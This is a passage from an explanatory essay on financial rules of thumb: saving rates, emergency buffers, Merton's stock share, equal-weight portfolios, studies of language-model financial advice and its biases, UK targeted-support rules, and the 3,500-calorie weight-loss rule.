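Unlike the woman in the example, who knows at 25 that her pay will double at 35, real people don't know what they will earn, and they may lose their jobs. Choi describes the best-known analysis of this uncertainty, by Christopher Carroll. In it, people with risky income who are impatient enough relative to their expected income growth should save a few months' income as a buffer and then almost nothing more. Carroll, and separately Gourinchas and Parker, estimated that the typical household behaves this way until midlife and only then starts saving seriously for retirement.

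In the example, a buffer of three months' pay is $10,000, which she can build by saving 5 percent of her pay for five years. The books' advice on having a buffer matches that of economists. Twenty-eight of the books recommend emergency savings for everyone, in amounts ranging from $1,000 to two years' income. Their advice differs from economists' once the buffer is complete, because the books recommend continuing to save at the full rate.

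Uncertainty about income also causes input errors. If the raise never comes, she earns $40,000 for all 40 years. Having saved nothing for the first ten, she has to cut her spending to $24,000 from year 11. Had she known, she could have spent $26,700 every year. On the γ = 1 measure, her loss from the mistake is only about 2 percent, provided she notices at once and does cut her spending by 40 percent.

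Uncertainty also makes the life cycle model too hard to solve by hand. A computer starts with the last possible year of life, when the person spends everything. It then finds the best choice for the year before, for every possible combination of savings and income, and works backward year by year to the start of working life. Winter and colleagues assume that no household does this, and they measured how much people lose by using a simpler method.

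They tested three rules. The first is to spend all current income. The second, from Milton Friedman, is to add current savings to all expected future income and spread the total evenly over the years left. The third, from Angus Deaton, was meant to be easy to compute while staying close to the best plan. They measured the loss from each rule as the extra consumption that would make a person who follows it as well off as one who follows the best plan. They conclude that the losses are "relatively low", and that simple rules can serve the two main purposes of saving, retirement and protection against a bad year.

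That result gives the books only limited support, because none of the three rules is to save a fixed 10 or 15 percent. Friedman's rule leads the woman in the example to exactly the plan that evens out her spending, but only because it uses her future income. The rule spares her the difficult mathematics, but she still has to estimate that income, which is also difficult. Evidence on actual households is more favourable to rules in general. Winter and colleagues cite a survey by Binswanger and Carman in which people who saved by a rule of thumb ended up about as wealthy as those who made plans.

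### The case for a rule that people will keep

Choi finds fallacies in the books, but also two advantages over economic theory. Ordinary people can work out the recommended action, and the advice allows for how hard it is to stick to a financial plan. He thinks the advice may therefore be more useful in practice, and that economists should build these features into their own models.

David Chilton, one of the writers surveyed, rejects the plan of saving nothing at first and a lot later because "it seldom works in the living room". He says that costs keep rising and that few people can suddenly go from saving nothing to saving a lot.

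Assuming no interest and no pension, a woman who saves nothing for ten years can match the 15 percent rule by saving about 17 percent from year 11 onward. She does not have to reach 40 percent. If she saves only 10 percent, she has $12,000 a year in retirement instead of $21,000. Someone whose pay has just doubled can probably save 17 percent, especially by setting aside part of the raise before getting used to it, as four of the books suggest. But someone who has never saved may not manage that, so the rule is safer for them.

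Some evidence suggests that blunt advice changes behaviour. Choi cites Felix Chopra's study of the radio show hosted by Dave Ramsey, one of the best-selling authors in the survey. Exposure to the show lowered households' retail spending by at least 5.4 percent. There is no comparable figure for people who have heard about the life cycle model.

### What language models advise

*AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of what happens when people ask a language model these questions. The researchers asked 1,000 US adults to write three messages to a model, one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend over the coming year, and one asking how to invest. After the researchers removed responses that looked machine-written or off topic, 952 sets of messages remained. The descriptions of finances averaged 43 words, and only 34 percent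 mentioned a dollar amount.

The researchers then simulated 1,000 people from age 22 to at most 89, with random raises, job losses, investment returns and deaths. Each year, every simulated person sent GPT-5.2, OpenAI's newest language model at the time of the main analysis, a message written by a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status, with the figures changed to fit. For example, a 25-year-old respondent wrote that they earned about $75,000, had $80,000 saved, and wanted to go out more without using up their savings. In the simulation, this message came from a 26-year-old earning $68,810 with $24,380 saved. GPT-5.2 recommended an emergency fund of three to six months' expenses and investing 15 to 25 percent of gross pay. A smaller language model converted the reply into dollar amounts, in this case $44,378 to spend and $17,845 to save. The simulated person spent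 and saved exactly those amounts, and the process repeated the next year.

Following the advice would have improved most people's finances. In every age group, more than a fifth of respondents had less than $10,000 in financial wealth, but almost everyone in the simulation had more than that by age 30. A third of respondents owned no stocks, but nearly all the simulated people eventually owned some, mostly through diversified funds. The advice also responded sensibly to what people wrote. The recommended saving rate was about 4 percentage points higher when a message mentioned inflation or a possible recession, and about 10 points lower when it mentioned financial hardship.

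The advice was still much like the advice in the books. Multiples of 10 percent made up 31 percent of the recommended saving rates, and multiples of $5,000 made up 34 percent of the recommended amounts. In retirement, over 98 percent of withdrawals were at most 4 percent of savings. Choi found that seven of the 12 books that give a withdrawal rate also give 4 percent.

The round numbers by themselves do little harm, because rounding a saving rate to the nearest 10 percent moves it by at most 5 percentage points, or $3,000 on an income of $60,000. Asking the same question again can change the answer by as much. When the researchers sent each message five times, the recommended yearly spending typically varied by $3,220 (the median standard deviation), and very little of that variation came from converting the text into numbers.

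The pattern over a lifetime matters more. The table shows averages for people with jobs, with saving as a share of after-tax earnings.

| Age | Saving rate, GPT-5.2 | Spending, GPT-5.2 | Saving rate, life cycle model | Spending, life cycle model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–29 | 21% | $34,600 | 40% | $25,500 |
| 30–39 | 19% | $47,800 | 23% | $43,500 |
| 40–49 | 18% | $53,900 | −4% | $64,900 |
| 50–59 | 14% | $54,900 | −48% | $85,800 |
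| 60–64 | 7% | $53,400 | −98% | $99,200 |

A negative rate means that people spend more than they earn, drawing on investment returns or savings. GPT-5.2's advice kept the rate near 20 percent from people's twenties through their forties. The books also recommend steady saving, but at a lower rate. People who followed GPT-5.2's advice averaged $2.1 million by their early sixties, compared with $1.3 million in the life cycle model.

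The clearest fault in the advice appeared when people lost their jobs. Their income fell by about half, and recommended spending fell by about as much, even for people with plenty of savings. Jobless people in their forties had an average of $488,000 in savings and received $22,800 a year in benefits, but their recommended spending was $21,500. In the life cycle model, people in the same position spent $48,600, because savings are partly for getting through bad years. Real households also cut spending sharply after a job loss, but most have far less savings.

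Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's later model GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results, including the round numbers, the low withdrawals and the cuts after job loss.

### What a fuller question changes

The researchers also wrote their own message, which they call the academic prompt. In it, they gave GPT-5.2 every relevant fact about the simulated person, stated what returns to assume, and told it to act as an adviser trained in life cycle planning. They also set a goal by describing a client who has no dependents and does not care about any money left after death.

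With this prompt, round saving rates and low withdrawals became much less common. Choukhmane and colleagues gave the figures in the March version of the study, but the July 2026 version describes the change only in words and charts. The July version also adds a comparison in which GPT-5.2 received people's own messages plus all the missing facts and had to answer directly in numbers.

| What GPT-5.2 received | Saving rates that are multiples of 10% | Withdrawals at or below 4% |
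|---|---|---|
| People's own messages (July) | 31.0% | 98.3% |
| The same, plus all the facts (July) | 18.7% | 92.4% |
| The academic prompt (March) | 14.6% | 8.8% |

For saving rates, the user's facts and the request for numbers account for most of the change. They had almost no effect on withdrawals, where the large drop, from 98 to 9 percent, came only when the message also stated a goal and assumptions. Most people never state a goal, and without one 4 percent is a defensible guess, since they may want to leave money to their children. The drop is therefore partly due to better calculation and partly due to the message asking a different question.

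The academic prompt also made the spending cuts after job loss smaller and shorter. It did not lead GPT-5.2 to rebalance, which means selling some of what has grown and buying what has not to keep the mix of investments on target. With either kind of prompt, the share in stocks rose and fell almost one for one with the market. The researchers attribute this to GPT-5.2 mostly advising where to put new savings and leaving existing holdings alone.

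### Too cautious, or cautious for a reason

To summarise the advice, Choukhmane and colleagues found the values of the discount factor (β) and risk aversion (γ) that bring the life cycle model closest to it. Risk aversion was 5.3, which is ordinary. The discount factor was 1.034, which means caring more about each year than about the one before it, and this is rare. With the academic prompt, the discount factor fell to 0.990.

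The researchers suggest, more charitably, that an adviser who wants people to save 15 percent might say 20 because people tend to save less than they are told to. Many of the writers in Choi's survey reason similarly.

The results give this reading only limited support. Someone who allows for weak willpower has no reason to tell a jobless client with $488,000 to live on unemployment benefits. And if GPT-5.2 had been correcting for human weakness, we would expect it to do so at least partly in the academic prompt, whose client is also human. More likely, GPT-5.2 repeated figures that are common in its training text, and those figures include some of the caution their authors intended. That caution may help people who follow advice loosely, but someone who follows the advice exactly could work for decades, live more frugally than necessary and leave a fortune unspent at death.

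The size of the fault depends on the benchmark, which is a model with chosen preferences and assumptions. In the simulation, nobody lives beyond 89 or cares about leaving money to heirs, and stocks return on average 6.4 percentage points a year more than safe bonds, as they did in the United States from 1925 to 2006. Almost nobody should withdraw less than 4 percent under those assumptions, but many retirees should under the 38-country record that Anarkulova and colleagues used.

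The preferences matter just as much. The researchers fitted them to the advice itself, which produced a strange standard for young savers. People in the life cycle model save 40 percent in their twenties and nearly quadruple their spending by their early sixties, which is close to the opposite of the textbook advice. This is probably because people this patient gain a lot by waiting to spend when they face job risk and expect high returns. GPT-5.2 did better than the benchmark at keeping spending even during working life. The finding about job loss depends less on the fitted preferences, since people with almost any reasonable preferences would draw on large savings in a bad year.

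The study's procedure may also have encouraged simple rules. GPT-5.2 ran at a low reasoning setting, to match what most ChatGPT users get, and had to answer ordinary messages in 200 words or fewer without asking a question back. The simulation also assumes that people follow the advice, and doesn't test whether they would.

### Who asks, and how

Since a reply depends on the message, people who write differently end up with different savings. To measure the effect, the researchers reran the simulation with messages from one group at a time, keeping raises, job losses and market returns the same.

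Messages from people who had not used AI for financial advice before led to about $100,000 (5.7 percent) less wealth at 60 than messages from people who had, almost entirely because the replies recommended saving less. Examples in the study suggest why. One experienced user told the language model to assume it was a financial analyst with over 20 years of experience, and mentioned $5,000 to invest, another $10,000 in savings and the maximum contribution to a workplace retirement account. One newcomer asked for a budget that would leave $200 a month in savings.

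Messages from people who got at least one of five financial literacy questions wrong led to about $46,000 less, or 4.1 percent. Messages from women led to about $60,000 less than those from men, also 4.1 percent. Both gaps came from a smaller recommended share in stocks, not a lower saving rate.

To separate the effect of what people wrote from the effect of a gender label, the researchers randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to the 83 percent of messages that did not reveal the writer's gender. When the label matched the writer, the share recommended for diversified stock funds in a single year's advice was 1.5 percentage points lower for women than for men. About two thirds of that difference came from what women wrote and one third from the label. Labels for race made no detectable difference.

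The part due to the label is hard to defend, because identical questions got different answers. The part due to the message is easier to defend in some cases than in others. Women asked more often about debt and safe places for their money, so replies that reflect this may give them what they want. But a newcomer's modest request isn't evidence that they will need less money at 60.

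## How to divide money among investments

A saver's main investment choice is how much to hold in stocks, which earn more than bonds on average but can lose a third of their value in a year. A common rule of thumb sets the percentage in stocks at 100 minus the saver's age, with the rest in bonds. A 30-year-old then holds 70 percent in stocks and a 60-year-old holds 40 percent. Some advisers start from 110 or 120 because people now live longer. None of these starting numbers comes from a well-known calculation like Bengen's.

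Age matters because young people have most of their earnings still to come. People usually defend the rule by saying instead that the young have time to recover from a crash. But a longer period also has room for more crashes, and in the standard calculation the two effects cancel, so age would make no difference without those future earnings.

### Merton's share

The economist Robert Merton published the standard calculation in 1969. Suppose a person puts a share w of their wealth in stocks and the rest in a safe asset that pays r. On average, stocks return m more than the safe asset, and the variance of their return (the square of their volatility) is v. The whole portfolio then earns r + wm on average, with a variance of w²v. To weigh return against risk, the calculation subtracts a penalty:

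value of the portfolio = r + wm − (γ/2) × w²v.

Here γ is risk aversion, as in the life cycle model, and the value is the certain return that the person would accept in place of the risky portfolio. As w rises, the return grows at the rate m and the penalty at the rate γwv. The best share is the one at which the two rates are equal:

w = m / (γv).

If stocks have an expected return 5 percentage points above the safe rate and a volatility of 18 percent, Merton's share for someone with a γ of 5 is 0.05 / (5 × 0.0324), or 31 percent. Few people know their own γ, but they can estimate it by asking how much they would pay to avoid a coin toss that adds or removes 10 percent of their wealth. Someone with a γ of 5 would pay about 2.5 percent of their wealth. Someone who would pay only 1.5 percent has a γ of 3 and should hold 51 percent in stocks, while someone who would pay 5 percent has a γ of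 10 and should hold 15 percent.

### Counting the pay still to come

The 31 percent applies to total wealth, which includes what a person's future earnings are worth today. The simplest assumption is that those earnings are as safe as a bond. A 30-year-old with $50,000 saved and future earnings worth $950,000 has total wealth of $1 million and should hold $309,000 in stocks. She has only $50,000 to invest, so all of it goes into stocks. A 60-year-old with $800,000 saved and future earnings worth $200,000 should also hold $309,000 in stocks, which is 39 percent of his savings.

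The table adds two more people with the same total. Its last column gives the yearly cost of following the rule of thumb, measured as lost guaranteed return on $1 million.

| Age | Savings | Earnings to come | Stocks by Merton's share | Stocks by 100 − age | Yearly cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $50,000 | $950,000 | 100% | 70% | $650 |
| 45 | $400,000 | $600,000 | 77% | 55% | $640 |
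| 60 | $800,000 | $200,000 | 39% | 40% | $10 |
| 70, retired | $1,000,000 | $0 | 31% | 30% | $6 |

The rule of thumb does surprisingly well. Both methods lower the share in stocks with age, and even the younger two lose less than 0.1 percent of their total wealth a year. Holding no stocks at all would cost the older two $7,700 a year. In simulations by Choukhmane and colleagues, GPT-5.2's advice similarly lowers the share in stocks after age 45.

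The close match at 60 and 70 is partly luck, since a γ of 3 would put the 60-year-old at 64 percent. The rule also leaves out pensions. If the 70-year-old's Social Security is worth $300,000 today, her total wealth is $1.3 million and her share in stocks rises from 31 to 40 percent.

The 30-year-old's result depends most on the assumption that her earnings are safe. A tenured teacher's pay is a lot like a bond, but a stockbroker's pay falls when the market does. If up to 27 percent of the 30-year-old's future earnings behave like stocks, she should still put all her savings in stocks. At 33 percent, she should put none of them in stocks, because her job already exposes her to as much market risk as she wants. A language model that calculates Merton's share for a young person therefore needs to ask what the person does for a living.

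### What a century of returns leaves unknown

The weak point of the formula is m, the expected return of stocks above the safe rate. People usually estimate it by averaging past returns. With a volatility of 18 percent, the average of 100 years has a standard error of 18 / √100, or 1.8 percentage points. If the century's average was 5 percent, the true figure could plausibly be from about 1.5 to 8.5 percent. Each percentage point of expected return changes Merton's share by about 6 points, so the 31 percent share could be from about 9 to 53 percent.

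More frequent data do not improve the estimate of the average return. A century of monthly returns gives 1,200 observations instead of 100, but the standard error of the yearly average is still 1.8 percentage points, because it depends only on how many years the data cover. Variance is much easier to estimate. Its standard error is about 14 percent of its value with yearly data and about 4 percent with monthly data. A 4 percent error changes Merton's share by little more than 1 percentage point. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) cites earlier work in which errors in expected returns did roughly ten times as much damage as comparable errors in variances.

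This input error is large enough to change which method is better for the 60-year-old. If he uses the century's average return, the share of total wealth he calculates for stocks is typically off by 11 percentage points, which costs him $1,000 a year on average. Setting his stock percentage at 100 minus his age costs him less if the true expected return is between about 3.4 and 7 percent. Most estimates fall in that range, so he might as well use the rule.

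The 30-year-old's answer, by contrast, stays at 100 percent unless her estimate of the expected return falls below 0.8 percent. A century of data would rarely produce an estimate that low if the true figure were 5 percent. The expected return is the most uncertain input, but it hardly affects her answer. Her answer depends more on how safe her job is, which she knows something about.

### Equal shares against fourteen optimisers

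People who choose among many investments face the same problem on a larger scale. Yuan and Zhou (2023), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, give the general formula as

w = (1/γ) Σ⁻¹μ,

where μ is a list of expected returns above the safe rate and Σ is a table of variances and covariances, which measure how the investments move together. With one investment, this is Merton's share. With 25, a person has to estimate 25 expected returns, 25 variances and 300 covariances.

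The formula also magnifies mistakes, because it turns small differences between similar investments into large differences in how much to hold of each. Suppose two stock funds both have a true expected return of 5 percent and a volatility of 18 percent, with a correlation of 0.9. An investor with a γ of 5 should put 16 percent of their wealth in each. If the estimated returns are instead 6 and 4 percent, which are small errors by the standards above, the formula puts 78 percent in the first fund and takes a short position worth 45 percent of their wealth in the second.

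The simplest alternative is the 1/N rule, which splits the money equally among N investments and needs no estimates. Tu and Zhou (2008), in *Markowitz Meets Talmud*, report that the rule is about 1,500 years old and goes back to the Talmud. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared it with 14 optimising methods on seven sets of returns. They estimated each method's inputs from past data, then measured the resulting portfolio's later Sharpe ratio (average return above the safe rate divided by volatility), the certain return an investor would accept in place of the portfolio, and the amount of trading. None of the 14 methods was consistently better than equal shares.

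Using figures typical of the US stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues also estimated that the calculation needs about 3,000 months of returns to beat equal shares with 25 investments, and about 6,000 months with 50. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who argues for simple rules, made the second figure famous as 500 years. Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, calls it "a great story" but finds the research behind it messier.

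Yuan and Zhou later derived almost the same numbers from theory. In their result, the calculated portfolio reaches only a fraction of the best possible Sharpe ratio S. With N investments and T months of data, that fraction is approximately

√[(1 − N/T) / (1 + (N/T)/S²)].

For S they used a yearly ratio of 0.5, or 0.144 a month, which is close to the US market's. The table shows the formula's results for different amounts of data.

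| Months of data | 25 investments | 50 investments |
|---|---|---|
| 120 (10 years) | 27% | 17% |
| 240 (20 years) | 39% | 27% |
| 600 (50 years) | 57% | 43% |
| 1,200 (100 years) | 70% | 57% |
| 3,205 (267 years) | 85% | 75% |
| 6,410 (534 years) | 90% or more | 85% |

Yuan and Zhou assume that equal shares reach 85 percent of the best ratio, so calculating beats equal shares only with more than 3,205 months of data for 25 investments and more than 6,410 for 50. With five investments, the same formula gives a break-even of about 640 months, or 53 years, though it works best for large numbers of investments. Someone choosing among a handful of funds therefore depends much less on equal shares than you would think from the famous figures.

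Equal shares can be the best choice. Yuan and Zhou prove this for the case where a single common force drives all returns and the remaining risks cancel out as the number of investments grows. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization* cites a related proof that an investor who guards against errors in the estimates ends up with equal shares as their trust in those estimates keeps falling. Someone who knows nothing about how the investments differ would then arrive at the 1/N rule by careful calculation.

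### Better inputs, or a mixture

Most investors know at least a little, and several replies to DeMiguel and colleagues build on that. In *In Defense of Optimization*, Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010) blame optimisation's poor results in earlier studies on the short samples used to estimate expected returns, which often gave implausible figures. When they used longer samples, or simple but plausible assumptions, optimised portfolios beat equal shares. In a 2025 restatement with the same title, they specify that the earlier studies had projected five years of returns into the future. By the formula above, an expected return of about 5% estimated from five years of data has a standard error of 8 percentage points.

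Two of the three work for State Street, a firm that manages money and sells investment research, so they have an interest in the answer. But their diagnosis fits the arithmetic, and the two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Both find that optimising on a short history works badly, but they disagree about whether investors can get better inputs. Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (2019), in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization*, show that an investor with modest forecasting ability gains substantially from optimising, even after trading costs. This helps professionals with that ability, but a person asking a chatbot about a pension has no obvious way to tell whether they have it.

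Another reply avoids some of the forecasting. *Optimal vs. Naive Diversification in the Cryptocurrencies Market* (2025) describes work by Kirby and Ostdiek, who set the optimiser to target only the expected return of equal shares. Before trading costs, the optimiser beat equal shares on most of the datasets that DeMiguel and colleagues had used. After costs, two of Kirby and Ostdiek's simpler strategies still beat equal shares, including one that used only estimates of volatility.

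Tu and Zhou found a way to use both methods. They put a share δ of the money in a calculated portfolio and the rest in equal shares. They describe the 1/N rule as "biased, but has zero variance", while the calculated portfolio is right on average but varies with the data. If π₁ measures the damage from the rule's bias and π₂ the damage from the calculation's variance, the expected loss is

(γ/2) × [(1 − δ)²π₁ + δ²π₂],

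and the best mixture has δ = π₁ / (π₁ + π₂). When the two kinds of damage are equal, the best mixture is half and half, and the loss is half that of either method alone.

Tu and Zhou simulated an investor with a γ of 3, 25 investments and 120 months of data. The table shows the guaranteed yearly return that this investor would value as much as each portfolio. The first row uses the plain formula, and the others use refinements named after the economists who proposed them.

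| Calculation | Alone | Mixed with equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Plain formula | −81.1% | 3.8% |
| Jorion | −7.9% | 5.8% |
| MacKinlay and Pástor | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Kan and Zhou | 1.6% | 5.1% |

Equal shares alone were worth 3.9 percent, which was better than all four calculations but worse than two of the mixtures. An investor who uses a mixture also has to estimate δ, but one uncertain number does much less harm than 350.

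Newer research examines when each method is better. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* that equal weights give the lowest variance when every row of the covariance table adds up to the same total, so each item contributes equally to the overall risk. They tested this on combinations of 13 forecasts of US stock returns, not on portfolios. Their method produced almost equal weights for forecasts one month ahead, but optimised weights did better for forecasts one or two years ahead.

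*Active Portfolio Management in Concentrated Equity Markets* (2026) finds that putting the same amount in every company does worse than holding the whole market when the largest companies are growing faster than the rest, especially in bubbles. In tests on data from 1995 to 2024, switching between the two portfolios earned more after trading costs than holding either one alone.

For an ordinary saver, the more serious fault of the 1/N rule is that its answer depends on which funds are offered. The rule would put 20 percent of someone's money in stocks if their workplace plan offered one stock fund and four bond funds, and 80 percent if it offered four stock funds and one bond fund, whatever their age or income. The research on 1/N is about how to combine investments given the same history of returns, not how much risk a particular person should take. The user's own facts are useful for deciding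 that. A language model might sensibly calculate the total share in stocks from the person's savings, earnings and pension, using a published estimate of expected returns, and then recommend one broad stock fund instead of trying to find the best mix.

### What drives a language model's portfolio

Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, tested whether language models use a client's facts in this way. They invented 1,000 clients aged 25 to 75, with incomes from $15,000 to $920,000 and savings of up to $8 million. Each profile also included the client's debts, dependents, education, marital status, investment experience, investment period and risk tolerance, from conservative to aggressive. They made these facts almost unrelated to each other across the profiles so that they could separate the effects. Four GPT language models received each profile with a list of 20 investments, from savings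 accounts to cryptocurrency, and had to divide the client's money among them and explain why.

A second statistical model, fitted to the answers, then learned to predict the share in each type of investment from the client's facts. Ross and Lo measured how much each fact contributed to the predictions and scaled the contributions to add up to 1. If the contributions are s₁, s₂ and so on, their concentration index is

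s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ².

The index is 10 × 0.1², or 0.1, if ten facts matter equally, and 1 if only one fact matters. Economists use the same sum to measure whether a few companies dominate an industry. The index is informative only if the second model predicts the answers well. For GPT-4o, the oldest of the four, the second model explained 88 percent of the variation in the share of stocks, and the index was 0.78. Risk tolerance contributed 0.88 of the total, and 0.88² is about 0.77, so the other facts together added almost nothing to the index.

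Ross and Lo call this "heuristic collapse", meaning that a decision that should depend on many facts depends on only one or two. They report that risk tolerance accounted for 57 to 88 percent of the predictive weight in most of the language models, and that the weight was more evenly spread in GPT-5.4. Their detailed results for stocks include figures slightly below that range. The table shows those results and the average similarity between two clients' portfolios, where 0 means no investments in common and 1 means identical portfolios.

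| Language model | Weight of risk tolerance for stocks | With web search | Similarity of portfolios | Change with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 81% | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% | 62% | 0.33 | +0.09 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 63% | 0.38 | +0.04 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 51% | 0.36 | +0.07 |

Web search made the portfolios more alike for three of the four language models. For GPT-5.4, the change from 0.36 to 0.43 means that two clients chosen at random had about 60 percent of their money in the same investments, up from 53 percent. This is probably largely because Ross and Lo required each model to look up interest rates, recent market performance and economic conditions, which are the same for every client. When search was optional, the one model they tested this way almost never used it. Kritzman and colleagues blame bad portfolios on inputs like recent performance.

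Search did have benefits. It spread the money over more types of investment, and it reduced the index for several of them. It also reduced rounding in the GPT-5.4 family. Without search, 89 to 97 percent of these models' percentages were multiples of 5, compared with 63 to 69 percent with search. Two other language models, acting as judges, preferred GPT-5.4's explanations when it had searched, though an explanation can mention facts that had little effect on the answer.

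### How much weight risk tolerance deserves

Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025) judged similar behaviour more favourably. Ross and Lo report that Fieberg's team gave 64 investor profiles to 32 language models and found that the models responded appropriately to stated risk tolerance. The team considers a strong response to risk tolerance broadly right because portfolio theory also makes it central.

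Given Merton's share, a heavy weight on risk tolerance is reasonable, but the "minimal integration of income" that Ross and Lo found is not. Risk aversion is in the denominator, so moving from a γ of 10 to a γ of 3 more than triples the share in stocks, and a language model that paid little attention to risk aversion would give bad advice. But two people with the same γ can need very different portfolios because of their savings and future earnings, as the 30-year-old and the 60-year-old do.

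Their other objection is that people report their risk tolerance badly, and overstate it when markets have been rising. Suppose the 60-year-old has a γ of 5 but reports a γ of 3 after a good year. A calculation using 3 puts 64 percent of his savings in stocks instead of 39, and costs him about $3,400 a year in certain return. The rule of 100 minus age does better here, costing him $10 a year, because it doesn't use the γ he misreported.

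Ross and Lo distinguish a client's willingness to take risk from their capacity for it, which depends on money, time and how soon they will need cash. A 62-year-old with small savings and no pension may be willing to gamble but unable to afford a loss. A language model that considers mostly willingness can miss this difference. The study by Fieberg and colleagues provides less evidence about capacity, because responding correctly to stated risk tolerance mainly tests how a model handles willingness.

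The index doesn't show how much concentration is too much. Ross and Lo avoid naming a correct portfolio, which avoids a dispute about expected returns, but they also don't report the index for good human advisers or for a calculation like Merton's. A weight of 55 percent on risk tolerance might be close to what such a calculation would give. In some cases a high index is clearly harmless. For tax-advantaged accounts, the most important fact was whether the client was saving for education, which had 73 percent of the weight in GPT-5.4. One of the accounts on the list was a college savings plan, which is useful mainly to people saving for college.

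The invented clients also limit the result. Each client's facts were unrelated to one another, so an old client was as likely as a young one to be an aggressive investor, unlike in real life. All four language models came from one company, and none could ask follow-up questions.

*Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) tested three newer language models: GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. In May 2026, each model received the same 1,000 client profiles five times and was asked to choose a portfolio with 30, 60 or 90 percent in stocks. Risk tolerance and investment period mattered most, but income, goal and age also affected the choices of all three models. This looks less like reliance on a single fact, although the study used a different measure and did not vary the clients' savings.

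Each language model gave the same answer all five times for 83 to 92 percent of clients, but all three models agreed for only 73 percent. Claude recommended the cautious portfolio to 28 percent of clients, while GPT and Gemini recommended it to almost half. For a 45-year-old with moderate risk tolerance, a $300,000 income and 30 years to invest, the estimated chance of being advised to hold 90 percent in stocks was 4 percent with GPT, 17 percent with Claude and 37 percent with Gemini.

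The models also adjusted for age differently. GPT's advice became steadily more cautious as clients got older, Gemini's changed mostly before 45, and Claude's became much more cautious at 62. A person who asks one of them gets one of several possible rules about age without knowing which, whereas 100 minus age is at least easy to recognise and question.

Some of this variation may come from the models' default attitudes to risk. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) gave three language models a risk questionnaire without describing an investor. GPT came out as moderately aggressive, Gemini as moderate and Llama as more conservative. All three adjusted in sensible directions when assigned an age, wealth or experience, so a person who supplies few facts presumably gets more of the default. Foltyn and Olsson (2026), in *The Worth of a “Wo”*, found a similar pattern with gender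 across 33 language models. Changing "man" to "woman" lowered the recommended share in stock funds by 1.8 percentage points, and giving more information about the investor reduced the gap but did not remove it.

### Advice for one person and suggestions for a group

In the United States, financial advisers must make suitable recommendations, and Ross and Lo explain that this requires assessing the individual client. A recommendation has to reflect the client's risk tolerance, age, income, investment period and need for cash. The duty also covers robo-advisers, automated services that build portfolios from a questionnaire. The "100 minus age" rule does not meet this standard on its own, and neither does a portfolio based almost entirely on stated risk tolerance. Ross and Lo conclude that current language models are probably not suitable financial advisers.

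Requiring individual assessment leaves out the many people who can't afford it or don't seek it. *PS25/22* (2025), a policy statement from Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, estimates that the markets for advice and guidance serve around 23 million consumers poorly. In response, it allows firms to offer "targeted support", which means suggestions designed for groups of people with common characteristics. The accounting firm PwC places this support between full advice and general guidance, and notes that it doesn't require a full individual assessment. For example, a firm might suggest the same mixed fund to everyone in their thirties who holds their whole pension in cash.

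The targeted support regime came into force on 6 April 2026. The government created a separate regulated activity for it, so a firm that provides targeted support is not legally "advising on investments" (Regulation Tomorrow, *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 regulated activities providing targeted support*, 2026). Firms still need permission. By July, 13 firms had applied, up from seven in March (Professional Adviser, *FCA reveals 13 firms applied for targeted support authorisation*, 2026). Barclays received permission in September (Professional Adviser, *Barclays receives targeted support authorisation*, 2026). On 1 December, the insurer Legal & General launched a retirement product that combines flexible withdrawals with targeted support and the option of buying an annuity later (Professional Pensions, *L&G launches retirement solution with embedded targeted support*, 2026).

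Language models may soon deliver some of these suggestions. Professional Adviser's *Plum approved for targeted support as it eyes advice market* (2026) reports that Plum, a savings app, received permission in October to provide targeted support and will be among the first to do so through AI.

Targeted support is a rule of thumb for a group that the firm has to define in advance. People can check whether they belong to the group, which makes a poor fit easier to notice, but this doesn't help someone who belongs and differs in a way the firm left out. The language models that Ross and Lo tested used nearly the same method. They sorted clients largely by risk tolerance and gave each group similar portfolios, but presented the result as personal advice.

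Britain is also making it easier for firms to give individual advice of limited scope. The regulator published the final rules in *PS26/27* (FCA, 2026) on 2 December 2026. They take effect on 2 June 2027, according to *FCA finalises rules letting firms give narrower advice on single money decisions* (Wraight, 2026). A saver could then pay for advice on one decision, such as how to invest a pension, without a review of all their finances. By Merton's calculation, though, that decision also depends on facts outside the pension, such as the person's other savings and how safe their job is.

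## The 3,500-calorie rule for weight loss

Researchers can test a rule about body weight within months by giving volunteers measured meals and weighing them, whereas rules about retirement and investment are hard to test because the results take decades. The best-known rule about body weight is that a person loses one pound for every 3,500 calories they burn beyond what they eat. (The calories on food labels are kilocalories.) Under this rule, someone who eats 500 fewer calories a day should lose a pound a week.

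Rachel Thomas (2012), in *Counting calories*, lists Britain's National Health Service and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) among the users of the 3,500-calorie rule. *Testing a proposed mathematical model of weight loss in women* (2024) still describes the rule as guidance in clinical weight management.

### The energy in a pound of fat

According to Today's Dietitian, the figure comes from Max Wishnofsky, a doctor who calculated in 1958 how much energy a pound of body fat stores. *A systemic challenge in dietetics* spells out the arithmetic. About 85 percent of fatty tissue is fat, a pound is 454 grams, and a gram of fat holds about 9 calories, so a pound holds

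0.85 × 454 × 9 ≈ 3,473 calories.

The arithmetic is right, but dieters also lose lean tissue such as muscle, which holds about a fifth as much energy per pound as pure fat. Lean tissue makes up more of the loss in people who start with less fat. *Nutritional Systems Biology Modeling* reports that the 3,500-calorie figure is roughly right only for people who start with more than 30 kilograms (66 pounds) of body fat.

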